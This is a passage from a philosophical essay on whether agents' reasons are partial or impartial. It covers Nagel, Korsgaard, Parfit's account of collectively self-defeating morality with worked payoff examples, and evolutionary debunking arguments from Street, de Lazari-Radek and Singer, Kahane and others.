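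4. If my reason is purely agent-relative, the impersonal judgement that this person has the reason does not give me a justification for wanting anything.

It follows that someone whose reasons are purely agent-relative cannot make the same judgments impersonally that he makes in the first person. To avoid this split, he has to see his reasons as reasons for anyone to want the same thing. Such reasons transfer "across the gap between persons", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

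Suppose a heavy crate has fallen on my foot. I think there is a reason to move the crate, and I want it moved. Now I imagine the same scene without considering which person in it is me. Someone has a crate on his foot. If the only reason to move it was that the foot is *mine*, I can still say that he has a reason to move it, but I have no reason to care whether he succeeds. Nagel would say that I have stopped treating this person, who is in fact me, as fully real.

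This argument is stronger than Moore's because it offers a diagnosis of what is wrong with people who care only about themselves. Its weak point is the requirement that a judgement about reasons keep its motivational content when the standpoint changes. An egoist can reply that he makes the same judgement in both cases, that the person under the crate has a reason to move it. He would make it about anybody, and he means the same thing by "reason" each time, but the further thought that he is that person is what moves him to act. Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the argument in detail in "Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons" (1974).

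People often need the thought "it's me" before they act. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He already believed that someone was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his own sack only when he realised that he was the one making it. This realisation changed what he did, although he had not thought that the other shoppers were unreal. Nagel would need to show that "it's me" cannot make a similar difference to a person's reasons. If he just insists that the impersonal judgement has to motivate people by itself, he is assuming that all reasons are agent-neutral.

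Nagel later gave up the general conclusion. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he kept a narrower argument about experiences such as pain. When I am in agony, the feeling itself seems bad, and it would be odd to think it is bad only because it is happening to me. So, plausibly, everyone has some reason to relieve my pain. But my parents could still have an additional reason to relieve it because I am their child. If two families each have a child in pain and there is only one dose of painkiller, both pairs of parents could accept Nagel's later argument and still want the dose for their own child.

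### Medlin's argument and Kalin's game of chess

Medlin argued that an egoist who judges that Tom and Harry should each win the race must want both of them to win, which is incoherent.

If Medlin's reasoning were right, many milder views would also be incoherent. Suppose two parents on a beach are competing for one life-preserver, and a stranger thinks that each parent should save his or her own child. By Medlin's reasoning, the stranger must want each child to get the life-preserver. The same reasoning implies that nobody could coherently accept any theory that gives people opposed aims and requires them to achieve those aims.

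Jesse Kalin replied in "In Defense of Egoism" (1970) with an example from chess. I notice that my opponent can put my king in check by moving her bishop. I judge that she ought to do this, but I do not want her to, and I sit quietly hoping that she will miss it. This state of mind is coherent. Kalin thought that an egoist can similarly know what other people ought to do without wanting them to do it.

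A person can approve of someone's trying to do his moral duty without wanting him to succeed. A prosecutor who is certain that the defendant is guilty can think that the defence lawyer has a moral duty to argue for an acquittal, and still hope that the jury convicts. This example avoids an objection that someone might raise to the chess case, that "ought" in chess describes only the best way to win, whereas a moral "ought" expresses approval. It also matters in the chess case that both players have agreed to a game in which each tries to beat the other.

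Medlin's conclusion is harder to avoid if moral judgements are not beliefs. Medlin began from the view, which he thought most philosophers shared, that ultimate moral principles are arbitrary, and he treated an egoist's principle as an expression of what the egoist wants. James Dreier argued in a 1996 paper on agent-centred norms that this creates a problem for expressivists, because they have to say which attitude a person expresses by accepting egoism.

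None of the obvious accounts of what the egoist wants works. If he wants only his own success, we have left out what he thinks other people should do. If he wants everyone to succeed, his desires conflict whenever people compete. He might instead want as many people as possible to pursue their own interests. That desire is coherent, but it gives him an agent-neutral aim. He would have to sacrifice his own interests if doing so would lead two other people to pursue theirs, which is not what egoists believe.

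Dreier's own solution is a preference for *being* someone who does what is best for himself, but this may not extend to other theories. If no solution works, that seems at least as bad for expressivism as for agent-relative morality, because people clearly accept that everyone should keep their own promises and look after their own children, and an account of moral judgement has to explain how they can.

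Realists do not face this problem because they think the judgement that Harry should try to win is a belief, and Tom can hold that belief while doing his best to beat Harry.

### Korsgaard on public reasons

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Kant, developed her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She took as her model Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a private language, a language that only one person could possibly understand. If nobody else could ever tell whether I was using a word correctly, then whatever seemed right to me would be right, and there would be no such thing as using the word correctly. So meanings cannot be essentially private. Korsgaard argued that reasons cannot be either:

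1. Reasons, like meanings, are normative, so it must be possible to get them wrong.
2. Nothing normative can be essentially private.
3. So reasons are public.
4. If reasons are public, one person's reasons can have force for other people.

She illustrated this with a student and a teacher trying to arrange a meeting. The teacher cannot talk now because she has to finish a letter, and the student cannot come at the time she suggests because he has a class. Each treats the other's reasons as counting in their shared decision, so the student does not ask why her letter should matter to him.

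The argument is flawed because "public" changes meaning between the third step and the fourth. The word "I" is public in Wittgenstein's sense, since every competent speaker knows the rule for using it and can correct a child who gets it wrong, but it refers to whoever says it. Similarly, everyone can understand the rule that parents have special reason to save their own children. A stranger on the beach could explain why each parent is running towards a different child, and could tell a father that he has mistaken someone else's son for his own. The father's reason is therefore public in Wittgenstein's sense, even though the stranger does not share it.

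Korsgaard anticipated part of this reply. She allowed that consistency might force me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, without forcing me to treat your reasons as my own. She thought the comparison with language could show why I must share them. If you call my name in the street, I can't hear it as mere noise, and if I walk on, I am ignoring you. You have given me a reason to stop, even if other reasons could outweigh it or I could reject it.

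People do normally treat each other this way, and someone who never did would be very strange. But understanding a reason may not always mean giving it some weight. I understand why my chess opponent wants to check my king, but this gives me no reason to help her. The example of the meeting also has a simpler explanation. The student and the teacher both want to meet, so each has to plan around what the other can do. If the student wanted the teacher to miss her deadline, he might give no weight to her need to finish the letter.

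### How much sharing shared aims require

Even if everyone's reasons did count for everyone else, it would not follow that everyone had the same aims. We can show this with a simple theory. Let b(*j*, O) be how well off person *j* is in outcome O, and let w(*i*, *j*) be the weight that agent *i* should give to *j*'s welfare. The theory ranks outcomes for *i* by the weighted total

Σ w(*i*, *j*) × b(*j*, O),

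where the sum covers everyone affected. Each person's welfare gives everyone a reason if all these weights are greater than zero. But two agents are certain to rank all possible outcomes alike only if their weights stand in the same proportions. Ann and Ben, the two parents who needed the same treatment, each gave their own child's loss three times the weight of the other child's. Both had some reason to help both children, and their aims were still opposed.

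Moore's argument, if sound, would restore shared aims, because he claimed that everyone else has *as much* reason as I do to aim at my good. Nagel's original argument would do so too, since it would leave only agent-neutral basic reasons. His later argument about pain shows at most that some of the weights must be greater than zero. Medlin's argument would mean that we could not coherently accept a theory of opposed aims, but it depends on an account of moral judgement that realists reject.

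Korsgaard's comparison with language supports only the claim that people can understand one another's reasons and criticise mistakes about them. That is possible even if I should give your welfare no weight. If she is right that understanding your reasons gives them some force for me, then I should give your welfare some weight, but she would need a further argument to show that your reasons should count as much for me as for you.

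## When everyone favours their own and everyone does worse

Derek Parfit objected to agent-relative morality because when all parents favour their own children, all their children can end up worse off. He thought that a moral theory with this result needed changing, though unlike Moore and Medlin, he did not find the idea that parents should favour their own children incoherent. He raised his objection to ordinary morality in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and developed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

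### Two parents who cannot communicate

Suppose Ann and Ben are strangers with one child each. Each can give either 1 unit of benefit to their own child or 2 units to the other's child. They cannot communicate, so neither can influence what the other does. As in the earlier case of the scarce treatment, each should count their own child's welfare three times as much as the other child's.

If Ben and Ann both help Ann's child, her child gets 3 units and Ben's gets none, which scores 9 by Ann's weighting. If she helps Ben's child instead, each child gets 2 units, which scores 8. If Ben helps his own child and Ann helps hers, each child gets 1 unit, which scores 4. If she helps Ben's child instead, his child gets 3 units and hers gets none, which scores 3. So each parent should help their own child whatever the other does.

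| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ann's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps her own child | Ann 4, Ben 4 | Ann 9, Ben 3 |
| Ann helps Ben's child | Ann 3, Ben 9 | Ann 8, Ben 8 |

If both parents do what they should, the outcome scores 4 for each of them. If each helped the other's child, it would score 8 for each parent, because both children would receive 2 units instead of 1.

More generally, let *x* be the benefit that each parent can give their own child, *y* the benefit they can give the other's child, and *k* the extra weight. Helping one's own child is better whatever the other parent does if *kx* is greater than *y*. Both children do better if both parents help the other's child, provided that *y* is greater than *x*. The problem therefore arises whenever

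*x* < *y* < *kx*.

Impartial parents never face this problem, because for them *k* is 1 and *y* would have to be both more and less than *x*. When *k* is 3 and *x* is 1, the problem arises for any *y* between 1 and 3. If *y* were 4, each parent should help the other's child even though they favour their own.

Parfit thought that people seldom face a case like this in pairs, because they can usually talk or expect to meet again. Large groups face such cases all the time. *A Better World* (Preston-Roedder 2014) describes a poor village whose fishermen have overfished the local lake. Whatever the others do, each man's children will be slightly better fed if he catches as much as he can. But if all the men do this, the stock will run out and their children will be severely malnourished.

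### What it means for a theory to defeat itself

Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone in some group successfully follows it, they thereby cause the aims it gives each of them to be achieved less well than if none of them had followed it.

The self-defeat is direct because it results from people succeeding in doing what the theory requires. An egoist who loses his friends because he constantly attends to his own happiness has a different problem, since his character makes him unhappy rather than any particular selfish act. The self-defeat is collective because no individual has made a mistake. Ann achieves her own aims as well as she can, given what Ben does.

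It also matters that *each* member of the group does worse. Ann can regret the outcome simply because her own child is worse off. Parfit was not making the utilitarian complaint that the children's total welfare is lower than it could have been, which would have assumed an impartial morality from the start.

Rational Egoism is self-defeating in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both keep silent, each will get two years in prison, and if both confess, each will get ten. If only one confesses, he will go free and the other will get twelve years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two egoists will each serve ten years when they could have served two.

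Parfit did not think this refuted egoism, which is a theory about what is rational for each individual and does not imply that people will do well if everyone follows it. But he thought morality was a collective code, an answer to how we should all act. If so, a moral theory is open to a serious objection when we would all do worse by its own standards if we all succeeded in following it.

An agent-neutral theory cannot be self-defeating in Parfit's sense. Suppose everyone's only aim is the greatest total benefit, and their acts together produce the best possible outcome. Nobody could have improved the outcome by acting differently, so everyone has done what the theory requires. People therefore never have to disobey such a theory to achieve its aims as fully as possible. If Ann and Ben were impartial, each would see that helping the other's child adds 2 units to the total and helping their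 own adds only 1, so both children would get 2.

People who follow an agent-neutral theory will not always do well either. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen discuss an example from Donald Regan. Two people each have a button. If both push, the world is better by 10 units, if neither pushes it is better by 6, and if only one pushes nothing is gained. If neither pushes, each has done the best they could given what the other did, but together they have missed the best outcome. Parfit discussed a similar case and concluded that the theory was only indeterminate. People can follow it and miss the best outcome, but they would also be following it if they reached that outcome.

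### Parfit's revision

Parfit wanted to revise common-sense morality only where it is self-defeating. He proposed that in those cases everyone should ideally do what will better achieve each person's aims. So Ann and Ben should each help the other's child.

Since some people may not cooperate, Parfit added that each person should cooperate if he or she believes that enough others will. Enough people are cooperating when even the cooperators' children do better than if nobody had cooperated. Suppose that 40 is enough in a village of 100 fishermen. If 60 restrict their catch, their children will be better fed than if no one had. But any one of the 60 could feed his own children even better by fishing without limit again. So love for his children is not enough to keep him in the scheme, and he needs a moral reason to stay.

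Parfit argued that common-sense morality already comes close to requiring this. If Ann and Ben could talk, each could do best for their own child by promising to help the other's child in return for the same promise. They would then have to keep their promises. The revision would extend this solution to people who cannot make an agreement.

Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If love leads each to save one of their own, they will save two children when they could have saved six. Parfit still did not want parents to love their children any less, because he thought such love was better on the whole, even though it sometimes has terrible results.

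The revision does give Ann and Ben a common aim, the outcome that scores 8 for each, but it does not make them impartial. Each child would do best if only the other child's parent cooperated. The revision requires Ann and Ben to give up these outcomes only because the common aim is better for both children than what they would get if both parents favoured their own.

When there is no such outcome, the revision changes nothing. In the earlier case of the scarce treatment, the child who gets it could not have done better, so each parent would still have a duty to try to get it for their own child. The same is true of the two parents on the beach with one life-preserver.

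Even when both children can gain, the parents may disagree about how. Suppose that without cooperation each child gets 1 unit of benefit. One joint plan would give Ann's child 4 units and Ben's 2, and another would give Ann's child 2 and Ben's 4. With the same weights as before, the first plan scores 14 for Ann and 10 for Ben, and the second scores 10 for Ann and 14 for Ben. Both plans are much better for each parent than not cooperating, which scores 4. Under Parfit's revision, the parents should cooperate, but they still rank the two plans in opposite orders and might have to bargain over which to choose.

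Parfit also considered a simpler revision, in which everyone should always do what will best achieve everyone's aims on the whole. This would make common-sense morality fully agent-neutral and give everyone shared aims. But he admitted that his argument did not support it. Most people might do better if everyone followed this rule, but some would do worse. For example, rich people with bodyguards and servants may have little to gain from a practice of helping strangers in distress. Anyone who says they should accept the loss because others gain more is assuming that morality is agent-neutral, which the argument was supposed to prove.

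### Whether common sense needs revising

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, doubts that Parfit's proposal would change common-sense morality. He cites Arthur Kuflik, who argued that ordinary morality already requires the fishermen to try to agree on a limit. It also condemns a man who keeps fishing without restraint while enough others hold back, because his children benefit unfairly from others' sacrifices. Parfit later accepted this point.

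Adams adds that loyalty and impartiality do not deeply conflict in such cases. If all the children gain from cooperation, none can reasonably feel betrayed by their parents. The serious disagreements arise when favouring one's own makes some people's children better off and other people's children worse off than they would be under an impartial morality. Common-sense morality is not self-defeating in these cases, so Parfit's argument gives no reason to revise it.

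This seems right, and it means ordinary morality is less wasteful than the parents' case suggests, but it does not bring people closer to shared aims.

Adams also questions whether self-defeat would be a fault. Parfit treats a duty as an aim that something should happen, such as that my child benefits or that I never lie. But a doctor may think that she should do her best for the patient in front of her, even if the time this takes keeps her from earning money for equipment that would help her later patients more. She is not trying to do her best for as many patients as possible over her career, so her principle has not failed in its own terms if following it leads to worse treatment in the long run. This reply works better for some duties than for others. Much of the point of Ann's duty to her child is that the child should do well, so it would be strange for her not to mind that the child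 is worse off because everyone has done their duty.

Another objection concerns Parfit's claim that morality is a collective code. Adams finds it "implausibly romantic" to judge a moral theory by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly, because nobody expects that to happen. He thinks it makes more sense to ask what would happen if people taught the theory in schools and encouraged one another to follow it. That is a reasonable way to choose a moral code for actual people, but perfect compliance is the relevant case here because we are asking what agents would do if they all knew the moral truth and acted on it.

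Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that self-defeat is never by itself a reason to reject a theory. A self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide people's choices and give us grounds for criticising them. Ann cannot choose what both parents do. If Ben helps her child, she can choose between 9 and 8, and if he does not, between 4 and 3. The theory gives her a clear answer either way, even though she and Ben would do better if they both ignored it.

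Whether this defence works for morality depends on what morality is. Kantians think we should act only on principles we could rationally will everyone to follow. Ann and Ben could not rationally will that all parents favour their own children in cases like theirs, so a Kantian has good reason to accept Parfit's revision. But if Ross was right that duties come from particular facts such as promises and debts, it would be lucky if everyone's duties together also made a sensible policy. Realists can take either side. Adams, for example, thinks that calling an act wrong partly means that people should publicly discourage it, and that this could be objectively true.

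### When everyone has reason to prefer wrongdoing

In *Non-compliance shouldn't be better*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2019) raise a similar problem for agent-relative consequentialism, the view that each person should bring about the outcome that is best relative to that person. They think a moral theory is unacceptable if it implies that everyone has more reason to prefer a world where they all act wrongly to one where they all act rightly.

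In their example, Charlie and Debbie each have a powerful desire to kill, and each will freely kill three children unless something reduces that desire. Each has one dose of a drug. If Debbie takes her dose, she will kill one child fewer. If she gives it to Charlie, he will kill two fewer. Charlie has the same choice. Agent-relative consequentialists usually explain the ban on killing by saying that an agent's own killings are especially bad relative to that agent. On this view, each should take their own dose, whatever the other does. But if both do so, each will kill two children, whereas each would kill only one if both wrongly gave their dose away.

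People can usually all obey a ban on killing by leaving each other alone, and Charlie and Debbie could too if both refrained. Once it is settled that they will not both refrain, the ban can give them conflicting aims, just as a parent's duty can.

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, replies that this problem is very nearly the same as Parfit's and that a solution to one will generally solve the other. The two problems can differ, because some philosophers think it is wrong to kill one person to save five even though the resulting outcome would be preferable.

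A consequentialist cannot just add a duty to cooperate, because consequentialism has only one rule. Hammerton therefore builds cooperation into the ranking of outcomes. Ann should rank the outcome in which she and Ben each help the other's child above every outcome in which they do not both cooperate, including the one in which both parents help Ann's child.

Ann and Ben then rank the same outcome first, but they may still not achieve it if they don't trust each other. If Ann expects Ben to help only his own child, she should help only hers, and the same is true of Ben. Both could therefore follow the revised theory and end up with 4 each, much as Regan's two people could leave their buttons alone. Parfit's own version has the same weakness, since it requires people to cooperate only if they believe that enough others will.

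Hammerton answers the charge that these changes are ad hoc by saying that common-sense morality is already complicated. He adds that the changes correct a mistake Parfit had identified, which is to look at the effects of each act separately and ignore what people do together. The changes seem reasonable, but they require Ann to rank one outcome above another even though her child gets 2 units in the first and 3 in the second. This looks less like special concern for her child than like a duty of fairness to Ben.

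### Whether impartial theories escape

In another paper in Campbell and Torpman's collection, Mark Budolfson argues that every plausible moral theory is sometimes self-defeating, including agent-neutral consequentialism. He imagines 1,000 people in separate booths who each choose A or B. If they all choose A, each gains 99 units of good, and if they all choose B, each gains 100. If their choices differ, everyone who chooses A gains 10 and everyone who chooses B loses 100,000. Budolfson thinks that each person should choose A, because it would be reckless to count on 999 other people to choose B. But if everyone does this, each gains 99 units when they could have had 100.

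For an impartial person, however, A is not obviously the safe choice. Choosing B when everyone else chose A would lower the total by about 189,000 units, but choosing A when everyone else chose B would cause 999 people to lose 100,000 units each and lower the total by almost 100 million. An impartial person should choose B if there is even one chance in 500 that all the others will, so Budolfson must assume that everyone is almost certain the others won't all choose B.

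A more complicated version of the case avoids this difficulty. The rules are the same, except that everyone gains 101 if exactly one person chooses A. If everyone chooses A, all have obeyed consequentialism, because no one could have improved the result alone, and each gains 99. If everyone chooses B, nobody has obeyed it, because any one of them could have raised everyone's gain to 101 by switching to A. Yet each gains 100, so everyone does better if they all disobey than if they all obey.

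Parfit could reply that people would also obey consequentialism if exactly one of them chose A, and that this would be the best outcome. Budolfson thinks this doesn't help people who have no way of deciding who that one person should be and who know that everyone will choose A. He thinks the definition of self-defeat should depend on what a theory requires of people given what they know.

This is a fair criticism of Parfit's definition, and it shows that people with shared aims can do badly even if they know the whole moral truth. But unlike Ann and Ben, they could solve their problem with a single announcement of who should choose A and who should choose B, because no one would then have any reason to depart from the plan. If someone announced that Ann and Ben should help each other's children, each would still do better by their own aims if they ignored the announcement while the other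 complied.

Preston-Roedder describes another way in which consequentialism might defeat itself. Parfit was concerned with what happens when people follow a theory, whereas Preston-Roedder asks whether a theory's merely being true could frustrate its own aims. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every plausible moral theory gives us the aim of making the world better in some respect.
2. The truth of some moral principles would in itself make the world better, whatever people believed or did.
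3. If a theory's truth would make the world worse than the truth of a rival, the theory undermines one of its own aims.
4. Other things being equal, we therefore have some reason to reject it.

If consequentialism is true, people can rarely choose a career or a spouse for their own reasons without acting wrongly. If morality instead permits such choices, people have what Michael Slote calls moral autonomy, the freedom to shape their own lives without the consequences of wrongdoing, such as deserving blame. If this freedom is valuable in itself, the world is worse in one respect if consequentialism is true, even though the only aim the theory gives people is that things go as well as possible.

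This argument can sound like wishful thinking, like believing in an afterlife because it would be better if there were one. Preston-Roedder answers that morality gives us aims and nature does not, so only a moral theory can fail in this way. The argument might also seem to prove that pain is not bad, since we would be better off if it were not bad. Preston-Roedder replies that pain would hurt as much even if it were not bad, whereas a true permission would change what we are free to do.

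The two cases may not be so different. A woman who has given up the violin because she thinks she should be earning money for charity still goes without her music, even if morality in fact permits her to play. She may have a freedom she does not know about, but it is hard to say how much that is worth.

The argument may also imply that everything is permitted, because we would then have the most moral autonomy. Preston-Roedder replies that life would be intolerable if everything were permitted, because people would come to believe that it was. But the argument was supposed to set aside the effects of people's beliefs. Preston-Roedder also gives a better reply, which is that other moral aims, such as respect for other people, can outweigh the value of autonomy.

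Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a prerogative like Scheffler's and not a duty to favour one's own.

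## Evolution, personal identity and the standing of partial reasons

Parents can coherently believe that they have special duties to their own children, and the fact that their children sometimes do worse as a result does not refute the belief. But they might give it up if they learned that humans hold it only because natural selection favoured ancestors who looked after their own children, or that a self is less unified than it seems. If well-informed people would abandon partial reasons on either ground, moral knowledge might give them shared aims after all.

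### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. People in very different cultures believe that they have reason to promote their family's interests, and that they have a greater obligation to help their own children than to help strangers. Hardly anyone believes the reverse. Street's explanation is that creatures who put strangers before their offspring would have left few descendants.

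Evolution influenced judgements about duty indirectly, because people do not inherit the judgements themselves. Our ancestors inherited something more basic, like the pull a bird might feel towards feeding its chicks. Once humans had language and could reflect, they endorsed many of these pulls, though they could also resist them.

Street thinks that if the pulls had been different, our considered judgements would have been different. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon afterwards accept them as mates. If we had evolved like lions, men might feel that the situation demanded such killings, and women might not hold it against them. If we had evolved like the social insects, we might devote ourselves to the whole community and value our own survival only as far as it was useful to others. A worker bee serves her own hive, so this devotion would not be impartial,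 though it may sound so. Two hives of reflective bees that needed the same hollow tree would have opposed aims, much like MacIntyre's patriots.

Street asks how the independent truths that realists believe in are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our beliefs. If there is no relation, forming our moral beliefs was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. In that case, we might have reached the truth by luck, but most of our beliefs are probably false. Street argues that reflection cannot correct them, because we can test a judgement about value only against other judgements about value, which have the same origin.

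Realists can instead hold that selection favoured people who grasped the truth about reasons, as it favoured giraffes with long necks. Street replies that this is poor science. Our ancestors' belief that they should help their children was useful because it led them to do so, whether or not it was true. Similarly, the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface is useful even though it involves no perception of what you ought to do.

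Street concludes that realism is false, not that we know nothing about value. On her view, truths about value depend on our attitudes, so we should expect the two to roughly match. Her argument applies to every moral belief that natural selection has shaped, and does not by itself favour impartial beliefs over partial ones.

### An argument against partiality alone

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accept much of Street's argument but think that one principle escapes it. This is Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, on which each of us should regard anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it. If only this principle survives, realism is safe and Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and the general happiness disappears. Their reasoning runs roughly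 as follows:

1. If a process that does not track the truth explains why a principle seems self-evident, its seeming self-evident is not a good ground for believing it.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth, and it explains why egoism and special duties to one's family seem self-evident.
3. Natural selection does not explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who acted on it would have spent on strangers what they could have spent on their own offspring.
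4. A better explanation of that belief is our capacity to reason, which helped our ancestors to survive but also lets us discover truths that do not.
5. So when universal benevolence conflicts with egoism or partiality, only universal benevolence keeps its standing.

The fourth step relies on a comparison with mathematics. Understanding advanced mathematics never led anyone to have more children, but perhaps selection could not have given us the useful parts of our ability to reason without the rest.

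Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that this explains how we could have come to grasp moral truths but doesn't show that we did. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, that explains why people hold it, and we don't also need to suppose that it is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could fairly answer that everyone, including anyone who assesses their argument, has to trust reason at some point. But people who believe in special duties to their children can also claim to have reasoned carefully.

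### Whether suffering is bad

Guy Kahane gives the most damaging reply in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but does not specify what anyone's good is, so the principle is empty without a theory of well-being, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit. Nearly everyone's theory of well-being includes the belief that suffering is bad, and no belief about value is easier to explain by natural selection. Street had already pointed out that a creature that enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

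Kahane concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma. If their argument undermines belief in partiality, a parallel argument undermines the belief that suffering is bad. The theories of well-being most likely to survive would be strange, such as the view that the good life consists in celibate communion with God. But if they can defend the belief that suffering is bad, people can probably defend partiality the same way.

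De Lazari-Radek and Singer might say that selection pushed us towards thinking suffering bad but that reason independently confirms it. Many people would say the same about special duties to their children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer might instead follow a realist reply to Street in Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* (2011). If pain really is bad, then selection led us to a truth by making us think so, even though the belief's truth did not help our ancestors survive. This reply defends the belief only if we may assume that pain is bad. Kahane does not decide whether we may, but if so, parents may presumably assume that they have special reason to care for their own children, and conclude that selection led them to a truth as well.

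Someone might say that we may assume only the convictions we are most certain of. I am surer that agony is bad than that I owe my daughter more than I owe a stranger. But this is a difference of degree, and many parents would be nearly as sure that they owe their own children more as they are that agony is bad.

Ben Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer by denying that selection explains our belief about pain. Kahane and Street seem to assume that injuries hurt, and to infer that selection favoured creatures who hated being hurt. Bramble suggests instead that even very simple creatures may have hated pain from the start because they could somehow tell it was bad for them, and that selection may then have favoured those that happened to feel pain when injured.

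Our hatred of pain might also have evolved together with the painfulness of injuries. Bramble finds this implausible because any unpleasant signal would have served the same purpose, whereas pain seems to *merit* our hatred. This is weak evidence, since a creature that evolved to hate a sensation might well feel that the sensation deserved it. But if Bramble is right, pain differs from partiality. Pain is hateful because of how it feels, whoever has it. My daughter is supposed to be special to me because she is mine, and however closely I studied the girl herself, I would not find that she deserves more from me than from you.

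### Partial aims under uncertainty

In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) think Kahane's dilemma matters less in practice than it seems to. They argue that a debunking argument should lower our confidence in a belief but never to zero, and that when we are unsure which moral theory is true, we should weight each theory's recommendations by how likely that theory is to be true.

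In their example, a woman can electrocute one person to stop a villain from electrocuting two others. She is 70% confident in a theory that forbids this and 30% confident in utilitarianism, which requires it. If her choice is equally important on both theories, she should refuse. If a debunking argument then reverses these percentages, she should electrocute the one person, even if another debunking argument leaves her only 30% confident that pain is bad. If pain does not matter, it makes no difference on either theory what she does, so that possibility cannot affect her decision.

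We can apply this method to Ann and Ben, the parents whose children both need a treatment that only one can have. Suppose each parent has confidence *p* in a theory that counts their own child's loss three times as heavily as the other's, and is otherwise confident in a theory that counts both equally. If both theories give the other child the same weight, the parent should count their own child's loss

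3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

times as heavily. When *p* is 70%, the multiplier is 2.4, and when *p* is 30%, it is 1.6.

Without the treatment, Ann's child would lose 20 years of life and Ben's would lose 30. If Ann has 30% confidence in partiality, she should multiply her own child's lost years by 1.6, which gives 32. That is more than 30, so she should still try to get the treatment for her own child. At 20% confidence the multiplier is 1.4, which gives 28, so she should let Ben's child have it. Doubts about whether the lost years matter would reduce both sides of the comparison by the same proportion, so they wouldn't change what she should do.

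But if the two children would lose the same number of years, neither outcome is better on the impartial theory, and even the slightest confidence in partiality is enough to give the parents opposing aims. So a debunking argument that made informed people much less sure of partial reasons would make conflicts rarer, but it would not give everyone the same aims unless it removed all their confidence in those reasons.

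Mogensen and MacAskill add that debunking might help utilitarianism even if it also reduces our confidence in it. Perhaps utilitarians have just extended an evolved concern for family and neighbours to everyone else. Common-sense morality stays closer to that concern, so debunking should reduce our confidence in it more. This is plausible, though they assume that the lost confidence goes to views on which nothing we do matters, rather than to some new and peculiar morality.

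### What selection would favour

The argument against partiality also depends on a claim about what selection would produce. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, points out that an evolutionary explanation must compare a trait with an alternative. Selfish people may leave more descendants than utilitarians, but people who sacrifice themselves for their children and grandchildren should leave more than either. Kahane likewise doubts that pure egoism would have been a good reproductive strategy in our ancestors' small, close communities. Natural selection may therefore explain why most people reject egoism.

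Hooker tests common-sense morality with the case of Jack, a man too old to have more children. Jack can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself, and his mother would benefit by far the most. Egoism requires him to help himself. Natural selection would presumably favour helping his daughter, because she is the most likely to pass on his genes. But according to common sense, Jack should help his mother if he has made no relevant promises and is on good terms with both women. Hooker thinks natural selection cannot readily explain this belief.

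The example shows that common-sense partiality does not simply track what would spread our genes, but a debunker need not claim that it does. Selection could have produced a rough tendency to love one's family, and people could have worked out the details themselves. We would then have to decide whether reasoning from a suspect starting point can justify beliefs. If it can, Jack's duty to his mother may be as well founded as universal benevolence. If it cannot, universal benevolence is also in doubt if it grew out of a narrower concern for others.

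Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also argues that egoism and utilitarianism stand or fall together. Andes thinks that belief in benevolence is open to debunking too, and that debunking is irrelevant anyway on the theory of moral knowledge that de Lazari-Radek and Singer share with Sidgwick. They think that we know basic moral principles by rational intuition, and that a belief can have a cause without being irrational. If a principle is self-evident, it is hard to see why the history of our belief in it should count against it.

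### Crisp's change of mind

Roger Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper, Crisp (2025) still rejects part of their argument. He argues that selection would favour a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's kin, so egoism is at least as well placed as impartiality to avoid debunking. He adds that even if a bias towards oneself was useful, that would not discredit it, since the ability to add 7 and 5 was also useful and we do not doubt that they make 12.

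Crisp thinks belief in special duties to one's kin can resist debunking too. Sidgwick wrote that such duties are "certainly not" self-evident when other people's happiness depends on us as much as our children's does. Crisp suspects most rational people would disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite the agreement of leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly tie benevolence to roles or reciprocity and generally approve of some self-love.

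All the same, Crisp now doubts that self-interest is rational. He asks us to imagine two distant planets. On one, rational beings throw away value for no reason, and on the other, they are entirely unselfish and give no weight to whose good is at stake. Crisp doubts the rationality of the wasteful beings more. This seems right, but it shows at most that reason does not *require* people to favour themselves. It might still permit them to, as Scheffler's prerogative does.

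In the end, Crisp does not endorse utilitarianism outright. Equally well-informed and capable philosophers disagree about these principles, so Crisp thinks they should suspend judgement, even though their own views will still seem true to them. Crisp suggests that they set aside the dispute between moral theories for now and study how moral beliefs arise and what could justify them. Agents who took this advice would not yet have converged on anything.

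### Why care about one's own future?

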